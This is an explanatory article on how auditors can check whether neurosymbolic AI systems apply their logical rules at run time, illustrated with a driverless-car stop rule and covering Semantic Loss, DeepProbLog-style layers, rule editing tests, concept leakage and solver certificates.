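# Auditing AI Systems That Reason With Rules: Rules Learned Inside a Network and Rules Kept in a Separate Component

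## The two designs and what an audit is asked to establish

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies written rules. Engineers use it when a system must handle messy input, such as camera images, and also meet requirements that people can state in advance, such as traffic law. An auditor looks for evidence that the system meets those requirements. The amount of evidence available depends on where the rules are while the system is in use. In some systems the rules are encoded in the numerical weights of a trained network, while in others a separate program reads them from a file and applies them.

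### Networks, symbols, rules and solvers

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a single number for "stop". The numbers the program multiplies by are its weights, and a large network has billions of them. An algorithm, not a person, sets them during training. It compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many examples, computes a measure of the error (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Run time is the period after training, when people use the finished system.

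A symbol, which many papers call a concept, is a named, discrete item that rules can refer to, such as "pedestrian" or "red light". A logical rule connects symbols with words like "and", "or", "not" and "if". A solver is a program that takes facts and rules and derives what follows from them. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the facts are that an electrical circuit is complete and that it has a light bulb, and the rule is that if both are true, the bulb is glowing. The solver derives that the bulb is glowing. The solvers used in *Logic-LM* are deterministic, so the same facts and rules always yield the same conclusion.

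*Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) explains that a symbolic system gives each concept its own identifier, while most neural networks represent a concept as a pattern across many continuous values. A programmer can search a rule file for the word "pedestrian", but a neural network usually has no single weight that means pedestrian.

*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) divides the field into an "integrative" approach, with the symbolic reasoning inside the network, and a "hybrid" approach, with a solver outside it. For an audit, the useful way to draw this division is by where the rules are at run time. In the embedded design, they exist only in the network's weights or units, while in the separate design, a distinct program applies readable rules.

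The published labels are a poor guide to which design a system uses. Chen classifies Logic Tensor Networks, a method that translates logical statements into part of the loss, as integrative, while d'Avila Garcez and Lamb classify it as hybrid. Real systems also don't always fit wholly into one design. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places reasoning on a spectrum from entirely implicit inference in a network to formal reasoning, with many blends in between. One product can easily contain both kinds of rules, in which case the auditor has to classify each rule separately.

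*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) traces the union of neural networks and symbolic rules to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described artificial neurons that compute "and", "or" and "not". For decades afterwards, much of AI research consisted of writing rules by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline of that work to the need for people to define the vocabulary and rules of every task, the programs' poor handling of messy real-world data, and their computational inefficiency. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, then became the dominant approach, but the resulting systems were harder to explain.

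A smaller group of researchers kept working on both at once. Besold and colleagues describe their method as a cycle of translating rules into a network, training it further on examples, running it, and extracting rules from it again. The embedded design descends from this work, while the separate design comes from the old rule-based programs. The separate design took a new form when language models became good enough at writing logic for a solver to use.

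### One rule, built three ways

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified driving task that works well as a running example. The input is an image from a dashboard camera, and the output is whether the car may proceed. The three symbols are green light, red light and pedestrian. The rule is that the car must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present, and must not stop otherwise. The rule does not use the green light symbol.

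One way to build this is to use the rule as a training penalty. Engineers train a network that outputs both the symbols and the decision for each image, and they add a term to the loss that grows as the network puts more probability on combinations that break the rule, such as a pedestrian in view and a car that proceeds. The best-known penalty of this type is the Semantic Loss. It pushes the network towards outputs that agree with the rule, but it is used only during training. At run time the network takes in the image and outputs a decision, and Marconato and colleagues state explicitly that the rule has no role at that stage. This is an embedded design, because the rule affects decisions only through the weights learned in training.

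Another design keeps the rule in a component separate from the network. The network acts as a concept extractor, which turns the image into symbols with probabilities, for instance 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The separate component, called the inference layer, applies the rule to those probabilities to work out the decision, in this case almost certainly "stop". DeepProbLog, a programming language that connects neural networks to logical rules, works this way. Its network may misread the image, but a decision that contradicts the rule, given the symbols, receives a probability of exactly zero. Some other inference layers apply the rule only approximately.

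The most recent way uses a language model, a network trained on text, to write the logic. In the system of Pan and colleagues the model translates a problem from English into facts, rules and a query, a solver derives the answer, and a last step turns the answer back into English. For the car, the model might read a sentence of the highway code and produce two lines of Prolog, a long-established logic programming language:

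```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so these two lines also cover the "exactly". If the facts include neither a pedestrian nor a red light, Prolog does not derive "stop".

Real traffic law takes more lines of code. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to translate twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. One rule forbids drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane on a road with such a line. The Prolog version has seven conditions, including that both vehicles are in the same lane, that the lane beside it carries oncoming traffic, and that the line between the lanes is solid and white. The English sentence leaves most of these conditions to the reader's knowledge of roads.

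This third build is also a separate design, since a solver applies readable rules at run time, but when the model writes those rules affects what a reviewer can check in advance. Zin and colleagues produce rules that a person could review before any car uses them. Pan and colleagues' system writes new logic for every problem, so reviewing the logic for one problem does not cover the next.

### Four questions for an auditor

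A standard definition, published by the EU's railway agency, ERA, describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far the audit criteria are met. Independent means that the auditors are not responsible for what they examine. The current international guidance, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), includes law and regulation, published standards, and an organization's own policies among the possible sources of criteria.

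Driverless cars now have criteria of this kind. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run an auditable safety management system and submit a safety case. Connected Automated Driving, writing about the draft, describes the safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The cars must also carry a data recorder.

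Suppose a car built as in the running example drives over a crossing while a pedestrian is on it. Asking whether the system followed its rules means asking four questions.

One question for the auditor is which rule the system applied. With an inference layer, the engineers can point to the rule and the symbols that went into it. With a language model and a solver, they can produce the logic that the model wrote, if someone saved it. With the training penalty, no rule was in force when the car made its decision, so the engineers can show only that they used a penalty in training. The network's record might even show a probability of 0.95 for a pedestrian next to the decision to proceed, because the penalty discouraged that pairing in training but nothing forbids it at run time.

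Judging whether the rule is right requires people who know the law and the road, and a solver is of little help. The rule in the running example would fail this check. Because it says "exactly when" and covers only pedestrians and red lights, it allows the car to drive into the back of a stopped lorry. It also doesn't allow for a variant that Marconato and colleagues consider, in which the car may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. The question arises in both designs, because somebody had to write the rule down even to compute a penalty from it.

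An audit is asked to establish whether the rule layer's inputs were right. If the record from the crossing shows a pedestrian probability of 0.2, the layer applied a sound rule to an incorrect input, and the fault lies in the concept extractor. A reasoning shortcut is a subtler fault, in which the network attaches the wrong meaning to a symbol but the car still makes correct decisions.

Chen argues that opaque steps before the solver are not a fundamental problem, because we call a person's argument logical when the conclusion follows from the premises, without asking how the person's memory supplied them. This seems a fair account of logical reasoning, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because the system failed by reasoning validly from the false premise that the crossing was empty.

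An audit may be asked to establish whether the property holds for all inputs. Someone investigating a single accident may need to examine only the inputs from that accident, but a regulator deciding whether thousands of these cars may use public roads needs to know whether the property also holds for images that no camera has taken yet. Marconato and colleagues phrase the property as whether the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road, which covers far more cases than any one record.

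*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, a 2026 research agenda for AI in regulated business processes, gives a similar list. In it, an auditor wants to know why the system took a step at that point, what evidence it considered, and whether it satisfied the formal constraints. The agenda concludes that no single explanation technique answers all three questions. These questions concern a decision the system has already made, so an audit must also establish whether the rule is correct and whether the system always follows it.

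### Inspecting, testing and proving

An auditor can inspect a system, test it or prove things about it, and each method yields a different kind of evidence. Inspecting means reading what is in the system, such as the rule file, the solver's code or the weights. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with what they should be. A test gives solid evidence about the inputs tested, but conclusions about other inputs assume that they resemble the tested ones. Proving means giving a mathematical argument that a precisely stated property, the specification, holds for every input in a stated set. The UN regulation relies on testing. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their cars comply with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

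The running example shows the difference between testing and proving. Three symbols that are each present or absent allow eight combinations. An auditor can write out all eight in a few minutes and confirm that the rule gives "stop" in six and "proceed" in two. Because the list is complete, this test is also a proof. The camera's possible images can't all be checked this way. A colour image of one million pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, can take 2 to the power of 24 million different values, a number with more than seven million digits. Almost all of those images are meaningless noise, but even the ones that show a street are far too many to try, so ten million test drives would still cover only a sample of them.

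A readable rule is valuable to an auditor because it is a general statement about symbols. One careful reading covers every case the symbols can describe, including combinations that never came up in training, and stays valid as long as the rule and the solver stay the same.

A single weight in a neural network, by contrast, is a number such as 0.0317, which is neither true nor false and cannot be checked against traffic law. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) describes neural networks as generalizing by interpolation from patterns they learned in training, so their behaviour in a new case depends on all the weights together. The auditor has to supply a requirement, such as "the car stops for pedestrians", and then find out whether the network meets it. Chiatti and colleagues call such requirements notoriously difficult to check in deep networks. Methods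 for proving them exist, but the guarantees often depend on simplified assumptions or a very large amount of computation.

There are partial exceptions. Chen built a network in which every unit settles on one of sixteen logic gates, so an auditor can read each unit exactly, though he concedes that nobody can follow a line of reasoning through 640 units. Researchers can also extract rules from an ordinary network after training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such rules often approximate the network's decisions without describing the computation that produces them. In those cases, an auditor who approves the extracted rules has approved only a summary of the network's decisions.

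The separate design also has limits. According to Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, an explicit symbolic part lets people check requirements every time the system operates, which gives stronger assurance than a single evaluation. They add that the resulting explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network arrived at its symbols. An auditor can check all eight combinations of concepts, but the number of possible inputs to the concept extractor still has seven million digits.

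Even the eight combinations are evidence of how the car behaves only if the program that steers it applies the rule. The car's repository could contain a flawless rule file that the engineers used only to calculate a penalty during training. Reading that file would establish very little about what the car does at a crossing.

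## Finding out whether the rules act when the system runs

An auditor's first job is to find out whether the running system consults the rule file, because engineers can truthfully say that either design "incorporates traffic rules". Some architectures use the rules in training, some at run time, and some at both stages.

### What four architectures do with the rule

Marconato and colleagues write the equations of four well-studied architectures in a shared notation, where x is the input image, y is the decision, K is the rule and c is a full list of symbol values, such as "red light present, pedestrian absent, green light absent". The concept extractor gives each c a probability p(c | x). The term 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} equals 1 if the symbols and the decision together satisfy the rule, and 0 if they break it.

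A probabilistic reasoning layer of the DeepProbLog type computes

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c,y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

The probability of a decision is the total probability of the symbol combinations that allow it under the rule. Z scales the probabilities of the decisions so that they add up to one.

In the running example, the image has a probability of 0.9 of showing a red light and 0.2 of showing a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability is 0.18 that both are present, 0.72 that only the red light is, 0.02 that only the pedestrian is, and 0.08 that neither is. The rule requires "stop" in every case except the last, so the layer gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. According to Marra and colleagues, independence is a modelling choice, and DeepProbLog's rules can also express symbols that depend on each other.

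The Semantic Loss contains the same sum:

$$\mathrm{SL} = -\log \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c,y) \models K\}\; p_\theta(c \mid x)$$

Here y is the correct decision from the training data, and the result is a penalty. If the correct decision for the example image is "stop", the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If it is "proceed", the penalty is −log 0.08, or about 2.5. Engineers multiply the penalty by a weight μ and add the product to the ordinary loss, which measures the error in the network's own decision.

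At run time the program doesn't compute this sum, and the car follows the network's own output for the decision. That output may be 0.92 for the example image, but it may also be 0.97 or 0.30, because the symbol values don't constrain it.

Logic Tensor Networks use the rule at both stages. In training they minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathcal{T}_K\big(p(C \mid x),\, \mathbb{1}\{Y = y\}\big)$$

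where D is the training set and T is the rule rewritten in fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. At run time the program takes the most probable combination of symbols and picks the decision that satisfies the rewritten rule best. The rewriting can distort the rule, since logically equivalent rules may turn into different fuzzy functions. A common fuzzy version of "a or b" is a + b − ab. It gives "red light or pedestrian" a value of 0.92, the same as the probabilistic layer. But it gives "red light or red light" 0.99, although this means no more than "red light", which has 0.9.

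Abductive learning works backwards from the correct decision during training:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'} \; d(\bar{c}, c') \quad \text{such that} \quad (c', y) \models K$$

The training method starts from the extractor's most probable symbols, c̄, and searches for the nearest combination that gives the correct decision under the rule. The distance d could be the number of symbols that differ. The method then trains the extractor on that combination as if a person had supplied it as the label. Suppose the correct decision is "stop" but the extractor has found neither a pedestrian nor a red light. Adding either one would fix the mismatch with one change, and choosing the wrong one can contribute to a reasoning shortcut. At run time, the extractor supplies the symbols and the rule determines the decision.

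| Architecture | Rule in training | Rule at run time | Can the output break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog type | Links symbols to the correct decision | Computes the decision | No |
| Semantic Loss | Adds a penalty | None | Yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Scores the symbols | Selects the decision | Yes, if the most probable symbols already conflict with the rule |
| Abductive learning | Corrects the symbols | Derives the decision | No |

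The conflict in the Logic Tensor Networks row could arise if K also included a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the extractor gives both colors a value above 0.5, no decision satisfies K, but the program still returns a decision. A DeepProbLog-type layer would give the impossible combination zero weight and rescale the weights of the other combinations. In all four rows, the answer is about the symbols the network outputs, which may not match what is on the street.

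Researchers disagree about how to label Logic Tensor Networks, which engineers train jointly with the rule. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) groups them with methods that provide only a soft training signal, but Marconato and colleagues describe them as also using the rule at run time. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) comes closer to what an audit needs because it classifies systems by what happens when they run. However, it separates constraints built into a network's layers from explicit symbolic solving, and a DeepProbLog-type layer could arguably go in either category. For an audit, it's enough to know whether changing the readable rule changes the running system's decisions. If it does, the system has a separate design with respect to that rule, however the engineers trained it.

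### Encouraging compliance and enforcing it

Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Penalties and rewards encourage compliance, but they permit trade-offs. In the Semantic Loss, the weight μ sets how much a violation adds to the loss, and training can produce a network that breaks the rule for some images if this reduces the ordinary error enough. An explicit decision layer can enforce compliance by checking each proposed output against a formal specification and then restricting, repairing or rejecting it.

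A layer that enforces a rule also enforces any mistakes in it. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, asked language models to write formulas for 18 tasks and used the formulas both in an enforcing layer and as a Semantic Loss. They point out that a wrong formula can make a correct answer impossible in the layer, but acts only as a bias in the loss. In one task, a small model wrote a formula that admitted 2% of the valid combinations. With that formula, the layer's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.11 below the 0.81 it achieved with the correct formula.

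A run-time shield is an enforcing component placed between a trained system and its actions. If the network trained with the Semantic Loss outputs "proceed" for the example image, a shield that reads the symbol values detects a red light at 0.9 and substitutes "stop". For this rule, the shield turns an embedded design into a separate one. Marra and colleagues add that shields can work during training to keep a system that learns by trial and error from trying dangerous actions.

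A shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. If the shield treats every symbol below 0.5 as absent, it will ignore the pedestrian at 0.2. Marra and colleagues suggest weaker guarantees when a full one isn't feasible, such as bounds on the probability of a violation, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. An auditor who finds a shield should ask for these assumptions in writing, because a claim that the system "never passes a red light" may hold only for lights that the camera network rates above 0.5 in daylight.

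### Why a low violation rate doesn't answer the question

Running a system on many inputs and finding very few violations does not show that the rule is in force, because a network can learn to comply without any access to the rule. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated tasks in which a network must produce a list of true and false values, and a logical formula determines which lists are allowed. With two clauses in the formula for every variable, an ordinary network with no access to the formula broke it in 10.46% of its predictions. A more expressive network, which predicts each value based partly on the earlier ones, broke it in 1.12%. With four clauses per variable, the more expressive network's rate was 0.00%. It had no access to the formula either, but learned the pattern from training examples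 that all obeyed it.

Even perfect compliance with a rule may mean little. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a digit classifier, trained with the Semantic Loss, that satisfied its constraint 100% of the time by moving probability away from the forbidden digit and spreading it over all the others instead of concentrating it on one.

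An auditor can learn more by testing the system on unfamiliar inputs. Kong and colleagues compare Sudoku solvers on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits and on a shifted set with 17 to 34, where the same rules apply. SATNet, a network that learns the constraints from examples, solved 98.3% of the first set correctly but only 3.2% of the shifted set. AKOrN, the best purely neural solver in their survey, still broke the rules in about 10.5% of the shifted puzzles, even after choosing among 4,096 candidate solutions for each. NeurASP, which reads the digits and passes them to a solver, never broke the rules with respect to the digits as it had read them. A jump in violations on unusual inputs is strong evidence that the system has no component enforcing the rules. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence that it has one, since the auditor may have picked inputs that the network handles well.

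### Editing the rules and watching the output

An auditor needs access to the system itself to check directly whether the rules act when it runs. The auditor should request the package that runs in the car, including its configuration, because the research repository may contain a different build. *Casper* (2026) describes a constraint-enforcing layer that engineers can add to an existing predictor without retraining it. Presumably they can also switch such a layer off without leaving a trace in the weights. The auditor also needs full-precision logs of the symbol values and decisions, a diagram of every input to the component that decides, and a test copy of the system where they can edit rules and set symbols by hand.

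An auditor can start with a quick check of the logs. If two images have identical symbol values, a DeepProbLog-type layer must return the same probability of stopping for both. If the log shows 0.97 for one and 0.30 for the other, something besides the symbols influences the decision. Matching probabilities are weaker evidence that the rule produces the decision, because a network can learn to approximate the rule, and a logging script could calculate 0.92 for the record while the car acts on another number.

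Editing a rule is a much better test. The auditor deletes the line `stop :- pedestrian.` from the test copy and runs recorded images through it again. For the example image, the probability of "stop" falls only from 0.92 to 0.90, so the car still stops, and an auditor who looks only at decisions will miss the change. An image with a pedestrian at 0.9 and a red light at 0.1 is far more useful, because the layer's probability of "stop" falls from 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 to 0.1. The same deletion doesn't change the output of the network trained with the Semantic Loss.

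A rule can look inactive when it isn't. DeepProbLog compiles its rules into a circuit, a data structure that makes the sum quick to evaluate, so an edit to the text file has no effect until somebody recompiles the rules. Marconato and colleagues note that engineers who use the Semantic Loss can discard the circuit after training. An auditor can check whether a system uses its circuit by removing it. If the system runs exactly as before, it wasn't using the circuit.

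The other detail is that the network may have learned the rule as well. In the enforcing layer that Bortolotti and colleagues tested, the network proposes probabilities for complete outputs, and the layer removes the forbidden ones and rescales the rest:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, q_\theta(y \mid x)\, c_K(y)$$

Here q is the network's proposal and c is zero for any output that breaks the rule. In a pathfinding task, two language models wrote formulas that were too loose, allowing 1.75 times as many outputs as the correct one. The F1 scores fell by only 0.03 and 0.01, and every output still satisfied the correct formula. The network had learned to avoid the outputs that the loose formulas wrongly allowed. Deleting a rule from such a system might have no visible effect, even though the layer applies its rules to every input.

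An auditor can test whether the rules act by adding one that forbids something the network does all the time. If the added rule is "never stop", a layer that enforces the rules must send the car through every red light in the recorded images. The car will keep stopping if the network has merely learned to stop at red lights and nothing enforces the rules.

A successful edit shows that the rule acts on the tested images under normal operation. But the program may have a fallback, such as using the network's own answer when the solver runs out of time, so it's worth shutting the solver down on purpose to see what the car does.

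### Paths around the rules

A rule can pass the editing test even if it only partly determines the system's answer. For example, the program might average the solver's answer with one that the network computes directly from the image. Most research on paths that bypass the symbols concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict readable symbols from an image and then the answer from those symbols. The last step is usually a small trained component, called the head, rather than a written rule, but the auditor's problem is the same.

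*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes designs in which the head receives the symbols along with extra values taken directly from the image. Engineers add this bypass because their list of symbols is often incomplete and accuracy would drop without it. An auditor can look for a bypass in the diagram of inputs, then test for one by fixing all the symbols by hand and swapping the images. If the decision changes, information from the image is reaching the head by a path other than the symbols. An auditor can also correct wrong symbols and see whether the decisions improve, which Espinosa Zarlenga regards as an operational test of whether the model uses its symbols properly.

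Concept leakage is harder to find, because the extra information travels inside the symbols. A soft symbol value such as 0.9137 has room for more than "a red light is probably present", and a trained head can learn to exploit the decimals. Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another. Leakage about the task occurs when

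$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

that is, when the predicted value of a symbol contains more information about the correct answer than the symbol's true value does. A predicted symbol can also leak information about other symbols.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured leakage by making the symbols meaningless. He used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 symbols. Before training, he shuffled the symbol labels between images, so that a photograph of a fish might carry the labels of a bus. A model that relies on the meaning of its symbols should then do no better than chance, which is 1%. A model that passes only zeros and ones to its head scored 1%. A "label-free" model, whose head reads continuous symbol values, scored 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it reached with the correct labels, so it evidently didn't depend on what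 the symbols meant.

Correcting the symbols exposed the same fault. When Park set 50 of them to their true values, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0% in the model with zeros and ones but fell from 64.8% to 61.2% in the label-free model. The label-free model got worse because the true values erased whatever information its head had been using in the decimals.

A theoretical result in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) helps explain why meaningless symbols can work so well. If a network represents an image with d numbers and the classes are separable in that representation, a number of random symbols proportional to d will very probably keep them separable. Long lists of soft symbols are therefore a warning sign. Rounding every symbol to zero or one before it reaches the rules removes most of the information that soft symbols can carry beyond their intended meaning, although it often lowers accuracy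 somewhat.

Leakage scores also need careful interpretation, because a low score can mean that the system does not use its symbols to reach its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two scores for several architectures, one for leaked information about the answer and one for leaked information about other symbols. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and 0.0124. An energy-based variant scored 0.0017 and 0.0000 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its symbols.

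*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that has only the true symbols. A bypass can also produce this surplus, so an auditor who finds one can conclude that information is getting around the symbols through either leakage or a bypass. If the car in the running example reliably stops for stationary lorries, although it has no symbol for a lorry, something other than the true symbols and the rule is responsible.

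A written rule is less prone to leakage than a trained head, because nobody trains the rule to use information in the decimals. Joint training can still make the extractor raise the red-light value whenever a lorry blocks the road. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, since a model with an incomplete list of symbols may need it to be accurate. The lorry example supports this view, because the leak makes the car safer. But the car's log would record a red light that wasn't there, and an engineer who corrected that symbol to its true value would cause the car to hit the lorry.

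## Checking the written rules and the program that applies them

Once an auditor knows that the rules act at run time, the auditor must check whether they are the right rules. In the separate design, the auditor can do much of this work on a laptop, without the camera, network or car, because the rule file and the solver are ordinary software.

### Five checks on two rules

The rule in the running example is two-way: the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Many written rules are one-way, which means that they fix what happens if a condition holds and leave open what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the engineers replace the two-way rule with these two, to allow for emergencies:

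- If there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop.
- If there is an emergency and no pedestrian, go.

A reviewer who reads the two rules one at a time would probably approve both. Writing out all eight combinations of the three symbols shows how the rules behave together.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Emergency | First rule | Second rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | – | – | Gap |
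| no | no | yes | – | go | Go |
| no | yes | no | stop | – | Stop |
| no | yes | yes | stop | go | Contradiction |
| yes | no | no | stop | – | Stop |
| yes | no | yes | stop | – | Stop |
| yes | yes | no | stop | – | Stop |
| yes | yes | yes | stop | – | Stop |

The first check is for contradictions. These rules conflict when the light is red in an emergency and there is no pedestrian. What the car does then depends on the program that applies the rules. The car stops if the program obeys the first matching rule and goes if it obeys the last. Prolog can derive both conclusions, which leaves the choice to the code that made the query.

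A DeepProbLog-type layer hides the problem. Suppose the extractor assigns probabilities of 0.9 to the red light, 0.9 to the emergency and 0.2 to the pedestrian. If the three are independent, the contradictory combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, more than any other. The layer drops this combination because no decision satisfies both rules. That leaves 0.28 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go", and rescaling gives "stop" a probability of 0.78. This figure does not show that the layer discarded almost two thirds of the probability. The scaling factor Z does indicate a problem, since it is 0.36 here and would be 1 if every combination allowed exactly one decision. However, the auditor can see Z only if the engineers log it.

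The next step is to look for gaps, which are situations that no rule covers. Neither rule applies when there is no pedestrian, no red light and no emergency. This is an ordinary open road, probably the situation the car will meet most often. Human readers fill this gap without noticing, because they assume that a car with no reason to stop drives on, but Prolog derives neither decision. This check finds only gaps that the symbols can express. For example, the table has no row for a stopped lorry, because there is no symbol for one.

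An unreachable rule is one whose condition can never be true, such as a rule for a light that is red and green at once in a system that forbids that combination. A redundant rule can apply, but deleting it changes nothing. For example, if someone adds "if there is a pedestrian and an emergency, stop", the new rule applies in two rows of the table, but the first rule already requires "stop" in both. Unreachable and redundant rules do no harm by themselves, but they often mean that the author misunderstood how the rest of the file works, and they can start to matter when somebody edits another rule.

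In the fourth check, a person has to compare the rules with the source text. The table shows that the rules conflict about red lights in emergencies, but not which rule should take priority. If the source is the emergency exception that Marconato and colleagues consider, then the repaired rule is "stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, or a red light and no emergency". That gives "stop" in five rows and "go" in three. If the source instead requires the car to stop at every red light, the repaired rule is wrong even though it has no contradictions or gaps. The comparison is harder when a language model wrote the formula, because the reviewer also has to catch translation errors.

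Finally, the auditor checks required properties, such as "the car never goes when there is a pedestrian", by looking for counterexamples. The repaired rule satisfies this property, but it violates "the car never goes at a red light" in the emergency row. The auditor takes that row to the people responsible, who have to decide whether the rule or the property is mistaken.

A property that passes the check holds for every combination of the symbols, but the proof doesn't show that the symbols describe the street correctly. If the extractor doesn't label a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, the car may drive on even though the proof is valid.

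### Forty symbols

A table of every combination of three yes/no symbols has eight rows and fits on a page. With 40 symbols, there are 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that tests a million of them per second would need almost 13 days to test them all. With 50 symbols, it would need about 36 years.

A solver avoids most of this work by reasoning about many combinations at once. To look for the contradiction in the example, the auditor asks whether the conditions of both rules can be true together, with P for pedestrian, R for red light and E for emergency:

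$$(P \lor R) \land (E \land \neg P)$$

The second bracket forces E to be true and P to be false. With P false, the first bracket forces R to be true, and the solver has found the contradictory row without trying any of the others. If the system has 37 further symbols, their values make no difference, so this one answer covers about 137 billion combinations. When no value is forced, the solver guesses one, follows the consequences, and backs up if they lead to an impossibility. Good solvers also save the reason for each dead end so they don't repeat it elsewhere.

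The other checks take a similar form. To find gaps, the auditor asks the solver for a combination that makes every rule's condition false. To check a required property, the auditor asks for one that satisfies the rules but violates the property. No known method is fast on every formula, so a solver sometimes runs out of time, and the auditor can't count a timeout as a pass.

### Certificates

When a solver finds a counterexample, it supplies the combination, and anyone can confirm it by hand. A report that no counterexample exists is much harder to trust because it comes with no example to check. Solvers can be large, heavily optimized programs, and one with a bug that skips part of the search could report the same result as a correct one.

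A certificate deals with this. Take the property that the car never goes when there is a pedestrian. The solver assumes the opposite and records each step until it reaches an impossibility:

1. There is a pedestrian (assumed).
2. The car goes (assumed).
3. No pedestrian, or the car stops (from the rules).
4. The car doesn't stop, or it doesn't go (it can't do both).
5. The car stops (from 1 and 3).
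6. The car doesn't go (from 4 and 5).
7. Impossible (from 2 and 6).

Lines 5 to 7 all use resolution, the rule that "A or B" and "not A or C" together imply "B or C". A checker confirms that lines 1 to 4 match the question and that each later line follows from the lines it cites. Because the checker doesn't have to search, it can be a far smaller program than the solver, small enough for people to read closely or even prove correct. The auditor doesn't have to trust the solver, because even if the solver has a bug, either the checker rejects the certificate or the certificate is valid and the answer is right. However, the certificate for a hard problem can be enormous.

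The auditor still has to trust the checker and the step that turned the rule file into the formula. If that step had dropped the red light from the rules, the solver could still produce a valid certificate, but it would be for a different rule set.

The same idea applies to individual decisions. If the car stopped because of a red light, a second program can confirm the decision later from a record of the rule and the symbol. If the car went because Prolog couldn't derive "stop", the record has to be longer, because it must list every rule for stopping and the condition that failed in each.

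Some programs that apply rules, often called rule engines, do not keep such a record. *Does SRL Pave the Road to Explainable Reasoning?* (2026) compares two engines for SRL, a rule language for data on the web. One of them, Eyeleng, tracks which rule produced each output. The other, built on a query program named Comunica, outputs its conclusions with no history of how it derived them. Both may reach the right answers, but an auditor would have to reconstruct the second engine's derivations to check them.

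### Testing the engine against the language

A rule file has a definite meaning only if the language it is written in does. Arndt, Schrijvers and colleagues warned that nobody had fully formalized the meaning of the logic in Notation3, another rule language for web data, and that existing engines interpreted certain formulas differently. When engines differ in this way, an auditor can read a rule correctly and still be wrong about what the engine will do with it.

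One remedy is conformance tests, each of which pairs an input with the result that the language's specification requires. In January 2026 Hochstenbach (2026) announced 916 tests for Notation3, most of them for the language's built-in functions. *Building Thoroughly Tested Semantic Rule Engines in the Age of GenAI* (Hochstenbach, De Roo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the collection, which by then had more than a thousand tests, on several engines. Three existing engines, cwm, EYE and jen3, departed from the published specification, while a new engine, Eyeling, passed every test.

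Eyeling's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Its developers built the engine and the tests in parallel, and a language model generated code from the specification and the tests, so the engine would be expected to pass. A comparison on Eyeling's project site still lists differences between the engine and the document that defines Notation3's meaning. For instance, when a rule concludes "false", the document treats this as a statement about which situations are possible, while Eyeling halts with an error. Eyeling may also lack the language's explicit ways of writing "for all" and "for some". W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules* (2026), a draft web standard, states that passing every test doesn't imply complete conformance.

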